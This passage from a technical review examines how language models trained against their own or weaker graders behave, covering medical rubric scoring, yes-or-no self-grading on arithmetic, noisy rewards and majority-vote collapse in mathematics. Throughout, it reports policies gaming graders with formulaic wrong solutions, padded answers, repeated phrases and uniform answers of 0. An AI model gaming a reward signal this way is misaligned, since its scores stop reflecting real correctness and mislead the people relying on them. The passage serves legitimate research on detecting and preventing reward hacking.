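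But the larger model could still improve at grading. Training on GPT-4.1's judgements closed 0.014 of the 0.039 grading gap between Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, a larger share than for Qwen3-8B (0.024 of 0.082). Qwen3-32B's answers got worse even though its grading improved. Either grading skill beyond 0.67 adds little to answer quality, or it helps but the interference outweighed the benefit. A cleaner experiment, which Ye and colleagues did not try, would train a copy of Qwen3-32B to grade, freeze it, and use it to grade a fresh policy trained only to answer.

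The larger model's drop may also be an artifact of the scorer, which was the original Qwen3-32B, the same model that the policy started from. Training on its own grades could teach the policy to match that model's particular preferences. Adding GPT-4.1's judgements would make the policy match them less closely, so the score could fall even if the answers were no worse. Scoring the answers with GPT-4.1 could have tested this, but Ye and colleagues report GPT-4.1's scores only for the runs without its judgements.

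Scorers differ enough for this to matter. The untrained Qwen3-32B gets 0.288 on HealthBench Hard from itself, 0.250 from Kimi-K2-Instruct and 0.147 from GPT-4.1. Ye and colleagues put the higher scores down to weaker graders' errors. Later results make that explanation look too simple:

- In *MeditronFO*, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gets 34.4 on HealthBench Hard from Gemma-4-31B and 50.2 from Qwen3-30B-A3B. OpenAI's own run, with GPT-4.1 grading, gave 22.8. Yet Gemma agrees with physicians almost as well as GPT-4.1 does.
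- *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, checked five graders on 6,853 of the physicians' labels. GPT-5 was too strict, and marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than physicians did. The largest open models were too lenient.

A lenient grader can still rank models correctly. In *MedPsy* (2026), three graders gave its finished medical models different scores but ranked them in the same order. This is reassuring for comparisons between models trained without any of the graders, but less so when a policy has been trained for hundreds of steps to score well with one of them.

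The smaller model's gain of 0.026 on 1,000 questions is also not much larger than the uncertainty in each score, and it might change if the training were repeated with a different random seed. The experiment covered only one number of judgements, mixed in one proportion, in one field. With only two model sizes, it cannot show at what point models stop needing a teacher, or whether that depends on size, accuracy or grading skill.

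Both models also had the physicians' roughly 44,000 criteria, a much larger source of outside help than GPT-4.1's 1,000 judgements. The larger model was trained without GPT-4.1 as a teacher, but it still used the physicians' criteria. In a separate run, Ye and colleagues trained on 4,000 synthetic questions with their own rubrics. This also improved the answers, but less than the physicians' material did.

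### Stronger graders in later studies

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B using either Qwen3-4B itself or a larger Qwen3 model as the grader. They trained it on 4,000 randomly chosen HealthBench conversations, tested it on the other 1,000, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Grader during training | Final score from that grader | Final score from Qwen3-32B |
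|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Of the policies compared, the one trained with the 4B model as its grader scored highest with that model and lowest with Qwen3-32B. Relying on the training grader's scores would therefore have led to picking the wrong grader. The two scores differ by 0.22, which shows how misleading a grader's scores can be when the policy has trained against it.

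External grading helped this small policy, but it is unclear how much. The final score was 0.06 higher with the 32B grader than with self-grading, but part of that gain may reflect the policy's familiarity with the grader, because the same model also scored the test. The 8B and 14B graders, which did not score the test, improved on self-grading by only 0.02. The pattern was similar when Lan and colleagues trained on one category of criteria at a time, such as accuracy or communication. The score was 0.66 with self-grading, 0.66 with the 8B grader, 0.67 with the 14B grader, and 0.71 with the 32B grader.

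They also trained policies of 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, but always with the 32B grader. Self-graded runs at those sizes would have shown whether the benefit of a stronger grader shrinks as the policy grows.

### Learning from the rubric without grades

A model can also learn from a rubric without a grader. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that a model writes much better answers when it can read the rubric first. On one set of medical questions, reading the rubric raised Qwen3-8B's score from 48.4 to 91.6 out of 100. The method trains the model to write answers closer to these when it cannot see the rubric.

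It uses two copies of the model. The *student*, which training changes, sees only the question and writes an answer. The frozen *teacher* sees the question, the rubric and the student's answer so far, and gives its own probabilities for the next word or word fragment. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's at every position by reducing

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}),\; \pi_T(\cdot \mid q, R, y_{<t})\big)$$

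Here $q$ is the question, $R$ the rubric, $y_{<t}$ the answer before position $t$, and $T$ the answer's length. $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, and $D$ measures how far apart they are.

If the student has just explained the usual interval between tetanus boosters, its most likely next sentence is another fact about tetanus. The teacher's input includes the requirement that the answer establish where the user lives, so the teacher gives more probability to "Which country are you in?". The student learns directly from that difference, whereas a grader's score covers the whole answer and does not show which sentence was responsible for it.

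Rezaei and colleagues compared this with GRPO, which used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as an external grader. They trained four models on medical questions and, separately, on science questions, with rubrics from a collection that language models had generated. The external grader marked about a million answers for the medical questions alone, while the self-distilled models needed no marks. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, scored the tests. The table shows average gains across two medical and two science tests, calculated from their results.

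| Model | HealthBench score before training | Gain with external grader | Gain with self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 19.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.5 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.2 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.6 | 2.3 | 4.5 |

The two weaker models gained slightly more with the external grader, and the strongest gained about twice as much without it as with it. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding, though the two methods differ in more than the source of the judgement. Most of the results come from single runs, and the differences for the first three models are too small to mean much. The external grader was also fairly weak, so a strong policy may have become too capable to benefit much from it.

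When Rezaei and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a stronger grader, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen-2.5-7B's best score rose from 35.5 to 36.7 on the medical questions and from 36.3 to 39.2 on the science questions. The medical score only matched self-distillation, but the science score exceeded it by more than 3 points. The value of a stronger grader can therefore depend on the field, even for the same policy.

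Higher rubric scores did not mean more reliable answers. Rezaei and colleagues used a language model to identify and check the medical claims in Qwen-2.5-7B's HealthBench answers. Training with GPT-4o mini as grader raised the number of claims per answer from 15.8 to 38.4 and the share of false claims from 30.5% to 45.1%, so the number of false claims per answer rose from about 5 to about 17. Self-distillation raised it to about 9. The checking model can make mistakes, but the difference is large.

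Rubrics also make the choice of grader less important. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as Rewards* that rubrics brought smaller graders' judgements closer to the desired ones and reduced the differences in results between graders of different sizes. A model that can grade itself with a physician's rubric may therefore still need outside help when it has no rubric.

An audit in *MeditronFO* gives some idea of how much harder that is. A clinician reviewed 60 items of medical training data and found factual errors in six. Gemma-4-31B, judging the same items against general criteria, caught three of the six. On HealthBench, where each criterion specified what to look for, the same model matched physicians' verdicts better than other physicians did. Six items are too few for a reliable estimate, but much of the model's apparent grading skill on HealthBench may come from the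 rubric.

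## Yes-or-no self-grading: how training exploits the grader

In the medical experiments, the grader had a physician's list of things to look for. Rentschler and Roberts usually gave their grader no rubric or answer key. It read an arithmetic problem and a solution, then answered one question, "Is the answer correct?" At first, training on its replies worked about as well as training on true answers. With more training, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the grader approved.

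### Learning arithmetic from "Yes"

The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model trained only to continue text. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. The policy wrote six solutions to each problem and acted as its own live grader, with the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. A comparison run used the same settings but gave a reward of 1 if the answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise.

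Accuracy soon rose from about 30% to over 90%, whether the reward came from the model's own grades or from true answers. Over six trials, the self-graded model's accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained on true answers throughout training.

Some of this gain probably had little to do with arithmetic. A solution counted as right only if a program could extract a whole number from a box at the very end, and a model trained only to continue text often keeps writing past the answer. Rentschler and Roberts showed the grader the extracted number and told it to mark an answer wrong if formatting made it impossible to find. A program outside the policy did this part of the grading, and the policy could score better on it without getting better at arithmetic.

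With Qwen3-4B-Base as the policy, the researchers tried frozen graders from Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Google, and a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy varied less between these graders than between policies that shared one grader. They see this as support for the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. But with two of the graders, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose at first and then began to fall.

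### What the policy learned to write

When the researchers continued the self-graded training long after accuracy had levelled off, the reward kept rising while accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions became formulaic. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others contained empty justifications such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

In one problem, Danny's order comes to $15 and the minimum for free delivery is $18, so he must spend $3 more. The trained model gave the answer as 12 before doing any working. It then added up the order to 18 and wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. The solution has numbered steps, a calculation and a final answer that matches the first, but the arithmetic is nonsense. Rentschler and Roberts think that such text exploits acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question.

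They next tried a panel of four graders: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average of the four log-probabilities, so one firm "no" lowers it sharply. If three graders give "Yes" a probability of 0.95 and the fourth gives it 0.05, the reward is the same as if all four had given it about 0.46. Accuracy still collapsed as before. The policy learned to produce wrong solutions that most of the graders approved.

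A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors, cites a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

### Showing the grader a few true answers

Putting the true answer into the grader's prompt on a small share of the training problems prevented the collapse. The policy did not see the answer while writing its solution, and the reward was still the log-probability of "Yes".

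Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when 10% of the problems had true answers, and declined only slightly when 1% did. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so 1% is about 75 answers.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the grader's standard of correctness. Their reward formula may also help explain why so few known answers were enough. Late in training, the grader might give all six solutions to a problem without a known answer probabilities between 0.97 and 0.99, whose logarithms differ by only 0.02. On a problem with a known answer, it might give 0.99 to a right solution and 0.001 to a wrong one, whose logarithms differ by 6.9, more than 300 times as much.

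The researchers do not divide by the group's standard deviation, so such a difference directly increases the size of the update, and one revealed answer could outweigh hundreds of ordinary problems. Standard GRPO would rescale both groups to the same scale, so 1% might not be enough with that method, though the researchers did not test this.

Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment, in which preventing collapse took far more outside grading. The researchers planted errors in a checker for arithmetic tasks. When the checker approved any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when training used a sound checker. The researchers had to use a trusted checker on every second training step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept writing "python". A planted error that works every time is probably easier to exploit than the natural weaknesses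 of a language model grader.

The amount of external grading needed to prevent collapse therefore depends on the grader's errors. The 1% result comes from one small model on one easy set of problems, more than 90% of which the model was already solving when the collapse began. A harder test is to label a tenth of the questions in competition mathematics, where models fail much more often.

### Why the same error rate does more harm on hard questions

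Suppose the policy answers a question correctly in a share $p$ of its attempts. The grader approves a share $t$ of the right answers (its true-positive rate) and a share $f$ of the wrong ones (its false-positive rate). Of all attempts, $pt$ are right and approved, and $(1-p)f$ are wrong and approved. The share of approved answers that are right is therefore

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

A grader that approves every right answer and 6% of wrong ones has $t = 1$ and $f = 0.06$. If the policy gets half of 1,000 attempts right, this grader approves all 500 right answers and 30 of the 500 wrong ones, so about 94% of the approved answers are right.

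Now suppose the policy solves only 1% of its attempts. The grader approves all 10 right answers and about 59 of the 990 wrong ones, so only 14% of the approved answers are right. The grader's error rates are the same as before, but there are far more wrong answers for it to approve by mistake. For 94% of the approved answers to be right again, its false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.06%.

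As a rule of thumb for hard questions, most of the grader's approvals are wrong once its false-positive rate exceeds the policy's solve rate. A weak policy therefore needs a more accurate grader than a strong one, but in self-grading the grader is the same weak model. This is one reason to expect stronger models to need less outside grading on a fixed set of questions. If developers give the stronger model harder questions, its solve rate falls and the advantage may disappear.

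When GRPO samples groups of eight answers to a question that the policy solves 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups contain a right answer. In about 36% of groups, this grader approves one or more answers, all of them wrong, so GRPO reinforces only mistakes.

### When noisy grades still teach

Training can still improve a policy when most approved answers are wrong, because GRPO also discourages the answers that the grader rejects. In the example above, a given wrong answer passes only 6% of the time, while a right answer always passes, so the right answer becomes more likely over many updates.

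Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into a threshold. A right answer earns an average reward of $t$ and a wrong one earns $f$, so the right answer's average advantage is higher by $(t-f)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In a simplified model of GRPO with only "right" and "wrong" answers, the solve rate changes at the speed

$$\frac{dp}{d\tau} = \eta\,\frac{t-f}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = pt + (1-p)f$$

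where $\tau$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $q$ is the share of answers that the grader approves. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of $t - f$ decides the direction. If the grader approves right answers more often than wrong ones, the solve rate rises. If it approves both equally often, the solve rate only drifts, and if it approves wrong answers more often, the policy unlearns what it knew.

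The formula also implies that, compared with a perfect grader, the 6% error slows training by about 6% at a solve rate of one half and by about 63% at a solve rate of 1%. Even with perfect grades, progress on a question with a 1% solve rate would be more than 100 times slower than on one with a solve rate of one half. A policy that never solves a question learns nothing about it from any grader, since there is no right answer to reinforce.

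Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly reversing some of the test results. The table gives accuracy on new problems after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model scored about 12.8%.

| Right answers approved ($t$) | Wrong answers approved ($f$) | $t - f$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
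| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results differ sharply between the last two rows. Training with a grader that approved slightly more wrong answers than right ones destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The model still learned something from training with a grader that rejected 70% of the right answers but never approved a wrong one.

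Two of the graders have the same $t - f$ of 0.3, but the policy improved less with the one whose only errors were false approvals. The formula predicts this for a policy that is usually wrong. At a solve rate of 12.8%, the lenient grader approves so many answers that $\sigma$ is more than twice as large as with the strict grader, so early progress is less than half as fast. A self-grader that is too strict may therefore be safer than one that is too lenient.

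*Rate or Fate?* concludes that, above the threshold, noise slows learning but does not lower the accuracy that the policy eventually reaches. The experiments were too short to confirm this. In the paper's theory, noisy grades both slow learning and lower the final accuracy when training penalizes drift from a reference model.

Models differ in how much reward noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although $t - f$ was still 0.4.

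Some evidence suggests that natural errors can also be harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used software tests that passed some faulty programs but passed correct ones more often. As the threshold predicts, the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training.

### Errors that the policy can find

By this measure, the grader that Rentschler and Roberts used looked safe. It taught the policy almost as well as an answer key did, so it must have strongly favoured right answers at first. The threshold did not predict the later collapse because $t$ and $f$ describe how the grader treats the policy's current answers, and training changes those answers.

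Suppose a grader approves 5% of ordinary wrong answers but all wrong answers that contain a certain phrase. If 1% of the wrong answers contain the phrase, $f$ is about 0.06. Training rewards the phrase, so it spreads. Once 90% of the wrong answers contain it, $f$ is about 0.9. Even if the grader approves every right answer, $t - f$ has fallen from 0.94 to less than 0.1 without any change in the grader.

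Rewards based on probability can even be higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one. If the grader gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for a correct solution without the phrase and 0.99 for a wrong one with it, training reinforces the wrong solution and discourages the correct one.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger can cause stagnation or collapse even if they are rare at first. In one study they review, after training against a language model judge, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". They list a theory of exploitable errors as an open problem, so nobody can yet calculate from a grader's initial error rates whether training will collapse.

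The time a policy takes to find a flaw in its grader varies widely. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B against a rubric grader that gave a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise in the answer. Across eight combinations of task and feature, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 in six and did not appear in the other two.

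The policy exploited a flaw sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good answers. On an instruction-following task, it took 116 steps to exploit a preference for particular words and 478 to exploit a preference for self-praise. A short run that ends well is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe. Ou and colleagues got their self-rewarding gains with Qwen3-8B within 48 steps, fewer than the policy took to exploit any of these flaws, although step counts from different set-ups are only roughly comparable.

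A stronger policy may also be better at exploiting errors. One feature that earned a bonus was a rigid output format. When told to use this format, Qwen3-4B did so only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features. It also came to exploit the format unusually slowly. A model that could produce the format reliably would probably have exploited it faster.

Stronger models' answers are also harder to grade. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a grader without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. In the notation above, $f$ rose from 0.32 to 0.83. A frozen grader can therefore become inadequate as the policy improves. In self-grading, the grader may improve too, so whether greater capability helps depends on whether the model gets better at answering or at grading faster.

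### A model that watches for its own rule-breaking

The graders described so far approve good answers. A grader can also look for bad actions, which may be easier to recognise. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies this with agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or looking up a customer's details. An agent may finish its task but break a rule on the way, for instance by overwriting a file it has not read, and *RLVP* penalizes such actions during training.

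In one experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on customer-service tasks so hard that it failed nearly every attempt. Rewarding only success would have taught it almost nothing, so any learning had to come from penalties. Either a fixed programmed rule or a critic (the same model as the policy) decided when to apply them. The table shows averages over three runs, taken from late in training.

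| Source of the penalties | Violations per attempt | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
| Critic that changed with the policy | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0 |
| Frozen critic | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0 |

The critic flagged every violation that the rule flagged, but it gave no useful training signal. The frozen critic failed in the same way, so Li and Shi rule out changes in the critic during training as the cause and attribute the failure to its false-positive rate of about 6%.

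That figure is the share of the critic's warnings that were wrong, not $f$ as defined above. For example, if a tenth of all actions broke a rule and 6% of warnings were wrong, the critic would have flagged only about 0.7% of acceptable actions. Random errors at that rate should hardly slow learning. The false warnings could still explain the failure if the critic repeatedly flagged an action that the task required, but the reported error rate alone does not show whether it did.

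The evidence for the fixed rule is also weaker than the paper suggests by calling it decisive on every run. A success rate of 0.33 ± 0.47 is exactly what three runs would give if one succeeded completely and the other two failed completely. The experiment does show that a critic can do very well on a detection test and still be useless as a reward.

The same contrast appeared with Qwen3-4B on airline customer service, where success depends on understanding what the customer wants and is entitled to. The model's criticism of its own work had an F1 score of 0.63 for spotting failed attempts after the fact, compared with 0.23 for fixed rules. But when the criticism served as the training reward, the average score went from 0.01 to 0 over 20 iterations, compared with a rise from 0.10 to 0.35 with the rules and from 0.09 to 0.50 with a reward for success alone.

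In self-criticism, the critic missed almost all violations of rules that depended on earlier steps, such as reading a file before overwriting it, even when it was given the rules. Larger critics did no better. A program can check such rules from a log of actions, so a small amount of outside checking may help more here than a stronger self-grader.

### Weak graders, strong graders and flawed rubrics

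A grader can fail because it applies its instructions wrongly or because the instructions leave something out. These failures are hard to tell apart when training uses yes-or-no grades, but with a rubric the grader judges each requirement separately. In a Scale AI study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to study both failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Because the model didn't grade itself, the study tests the effect of grader quality rather than self-grading.

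A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but never supplied a reward. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the training grader had just begun to give an answer credit. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

| Measure | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
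| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that were wrong, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that were wrong, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A difference of 9 percentage points in agreement on medical criteria thus became a much larger difference during training. One possible reason follows from the formula for approved answers. A policy learns the easy criteria first, so genuine successes become rarer as the harder ones remain. False approvals then make up a growing share of new credits even if the grader's error rate stays the same.

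The damage also showed up on HealthBench, which was not used in this training. With the weak grader, the medical model's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then fell to 0.277, losing a quarter of its gain. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

Making only the policy stronger did not remove the problem of a weak outside grader. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training with 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The larger models wrote better answers according to the panel, but the share of wrong new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

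Size is also a poor predictor of the grader's quality. The open model gpt-oss-20b agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical criteria, while the nominally larger Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%. In almost all of its disagreements, Qwen3-30B-A3B approved something that the panel rejected.

The weak and strong graders made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied the required point without stating it, or made a related point instead. For example, if a criterion required an answer to name a drug and explain its main risk, a grader might approve an answer that only named the drug.

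Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires rubrics but no grades or answer key. They had the policy write an answer with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write that answer without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers unaided. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so it can help in choosing when to stop training. The training reward was no guide with the weak grader, because it kept rising after that peak.

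The other problem lay in the rubrics, and better grading did not solve it. After medical training with the strong grader, the panel of three models chose the trained model's answers over the original model's on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

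The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a warning or a piece of formatting. Less than 9% depended on checking that claims were true or that the answer avoided a fault. A policy could therefore score higher by adding material, including false statements that no criterion covered. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are more balanced, but still put 76% of their weight on things an answer should contain.

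The panel's judgements are not human, and each configuration was trained only once. Still, the two problems call for different kinds of outside help. Showing the grader some correct verdicts may reduce its mistakes in applying a rubric, but it cannot add a penalty that the rubric lacks. Adding one requires someone to judge the answers without relying on the rubric.

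## Competition mathematics with no answers given

Competition mathematics problems usually have short final answers, so a model can train on its own majority vote, with no rubric, answer key or written judgement. He et al. studied this case of zero external grading. At first, training on the vote worked about as well as training on true answers, but with more training the models stopped giving correct answers. How soon this happened depended on a model's earlier training, and it happened sooner in the larger models they compared than in the smaller ones.

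### How the vote changes the model

The vote is typically among eight solutions to a problem. Solutions that end in the most common answer earn 1, and the rest earn 0. Although this is called majority voting, an answer can win with 20% of the votes if the rest are scattered.

He and colleagues work out the effect on a single problem. They start from a standard training objective, which maximises the average reward minus β times the policy's divergence from its current version. A large β means cautious updates. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form: it multiplies the current probability of each solution by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the solution's reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The factor is $e^{1/\beta}$ for solutions that end in the most common answer and 1 for all the others. If the most common answer has probability $p$, its new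 probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

and dividing this by $1-p'$ gives

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the most common answer by the same factor, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose the factor is 2, and the policy starts out giving answer A 40% of the time and answer B 35% of the time:

| Round | Answer A | Answer B | All other answers |
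|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

If A is correct, three rounds raise accuracy from 40% to 84% without an answer key. If B is correct, the same three rounds cut accuracy from 35% to 9%, whereas with an answer key they would have raised it to 81%.

He and colleagues prove that $p$ approaches 1 if the process continues, provided that the most common answer stays the same throughout and every update makes at least some minimum progress towards the best policy. Late in training, the remaining probability $1-p$ shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. If every update reaches the best policy, this factor is $e^{-1/\beta}$, so in the example the remainder would eventually halve each round.

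Real training takes smaller steps, and the researchers' default runs leave out the divergence penalty, so β is part of an idealised version of the process. They checked the assumptions on four problems, with 1,024 solutions per problem at each step. The most common answer never changed, and its share grew from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% within 50 steps. The vote is less predictable with only eight solutions, and in the example B would win the first vote about a third of the time.

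The theorem does not by itself predict a collapse. If the model converged on its initial most common answer to every problem, its final accuracy would equal the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, which is usually higher than its single-attempt accuracy. Accuracy can fall to near zero only if the most common answers change during training, which violates the theorem's first assumption.

### Early gains and collapse

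The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems. The tests came from two American contests, the AMC (2023) and the harder AIME (2024 and 2025). Early in training, the model that learned from votes matched or beat one that learned from true answers on all three tests. After that, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

He and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing the settings. They used five kinds of reward, based on either agreement or confidence, and nearly every configuration eventually got worse. Sampling more solutions per problem for the vote sped up the collapse, which came within 180 steps with 32 solutions and within 220 steps with 16. With eight or fewer, the model did not collapse during one pass through the data. A penalty on drifting from the starting model delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Even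 when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a collapsed model's output. The problem is to find $m+n$, where $m/n$ is the simplest form of a nested fraction. The model correctly finds 109/33 and adds the two numbers to get 142, but then gives 0 as its final answer. The vote counts only the final answer, and the model can give 0 for every problem.

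In their experiments, when Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed, its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 73.4% to 2.8%. But its scores barely changed on CRUX, a programming test (53.0% to 52.8%), and MMLU-Pro, a broad exam (51.1% to 50.2%). The model seems to have kept most of its ability to reason but stopped outputting the results. Rewarding confidence did wider damage, cutting the MMLU-Pro score from about 50% to below 30%.

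The example also suggests why the theorem's first assumption fails. The theorem treats each problem separately, but the same model answers all of them, so a habit that wins votes on some problems can spread to the rest.

He and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, using a reward for confidence instead of the vote. On 22 problems, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. But training on one problem could still help with others. The researchers picked six problems on which the highest reward usually went to a wrong solution, and training on them taught the model to solve two problems it had previously got wrong.

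### Training on a few problems

Training on fewer problems prevented the collapse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Performance stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer, but the model always showed reward hacking with 512 or more. With 32 problems, it drifted about half as far from its starting point as with 512. The researchers think that a small set leads the model to adjust to individual problems without changing its general behaviour. Memorisation may also matter, because a model can reach agreement on 32 problems by memorising 32 answers, but on thousands of problems it is easier to adopt a habit such as answering 0.

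In one run, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems that its majority vote initially got wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels matched the true answers, but the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. The model cannot have improved by learning the right answers to its training problems. The researchers cite another group's explanation that early gains from such rewards come from learning the expected output format.

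Small sets suit *test-time training*, in which a model trains on the very problems that it has to solve, without seeing the answers. On the 40 problems of AMC 2023, the model improved and did not collapse. In another experiment, two models trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024:

| Model | Majority vote of 1,024 attempts before training | Average single attempt after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
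| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

Both models finished well above the accuracy of their original votes, though under the theorem they should have only matched it. The winning answers must have changed here too, but this time more often from wrong to right. The larger model gained more over its original vote, in a setting where collapse was not a problem.

### The model collapse step

He et al. measured the collapse by the *model collapse step*, the training step at which *reward accuracy* drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of solutions that the vote grades correctly. Even when the vote picks a wrong answer, it correctly gives 0 to solutions with other wrong answers, so reward accuracy can stay well above zero. It drops below 1% only when almost all the solutions agree on wrong answers.

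The researchers measured the collapse step for seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, using settings that speed up the collapse. The models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. The researchers also trained each model on true answers and recorded how much it improved on AIME 2024. The models that had lasted longer with voting improved more. The collapse step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares the accuracy of one attempt with the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is right. Measuring the collapse step also took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models on true answers.

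The evidence is encouraging but limited. The seven collapse steps fall into two clusters, one below 25 and one above 110, so a strong correlation could come mostly from the gap between them. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems. The paper describes the measurement as needing no true answers, but computing reward accuracy requires an answer key. A developer without one would need a substitute, such as the step at which the votes become nearly unanimous.

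A comparison of 11 Qwen and Llama models shows which kinds of capability help. He and colleagues trained each on majority votes and looked at three differences:

- **Earlier training.** Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of the same size with additional training on worked solutions, kept its reward accuracy above 80%. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. Llama models with extra training in mathematics, on example answers or as chat assistants lasted longer, but they all collapsed eventually.
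- **Generation.** Qwen3 models were more stable than Qwen2.5 models.
- **Size.** Qwen3-1.7B lasted much longer than Qwen3-4B. OctoThinker-3B, a Llama model with extra mathematical training, outlasted the 8B version by about 40 steps.

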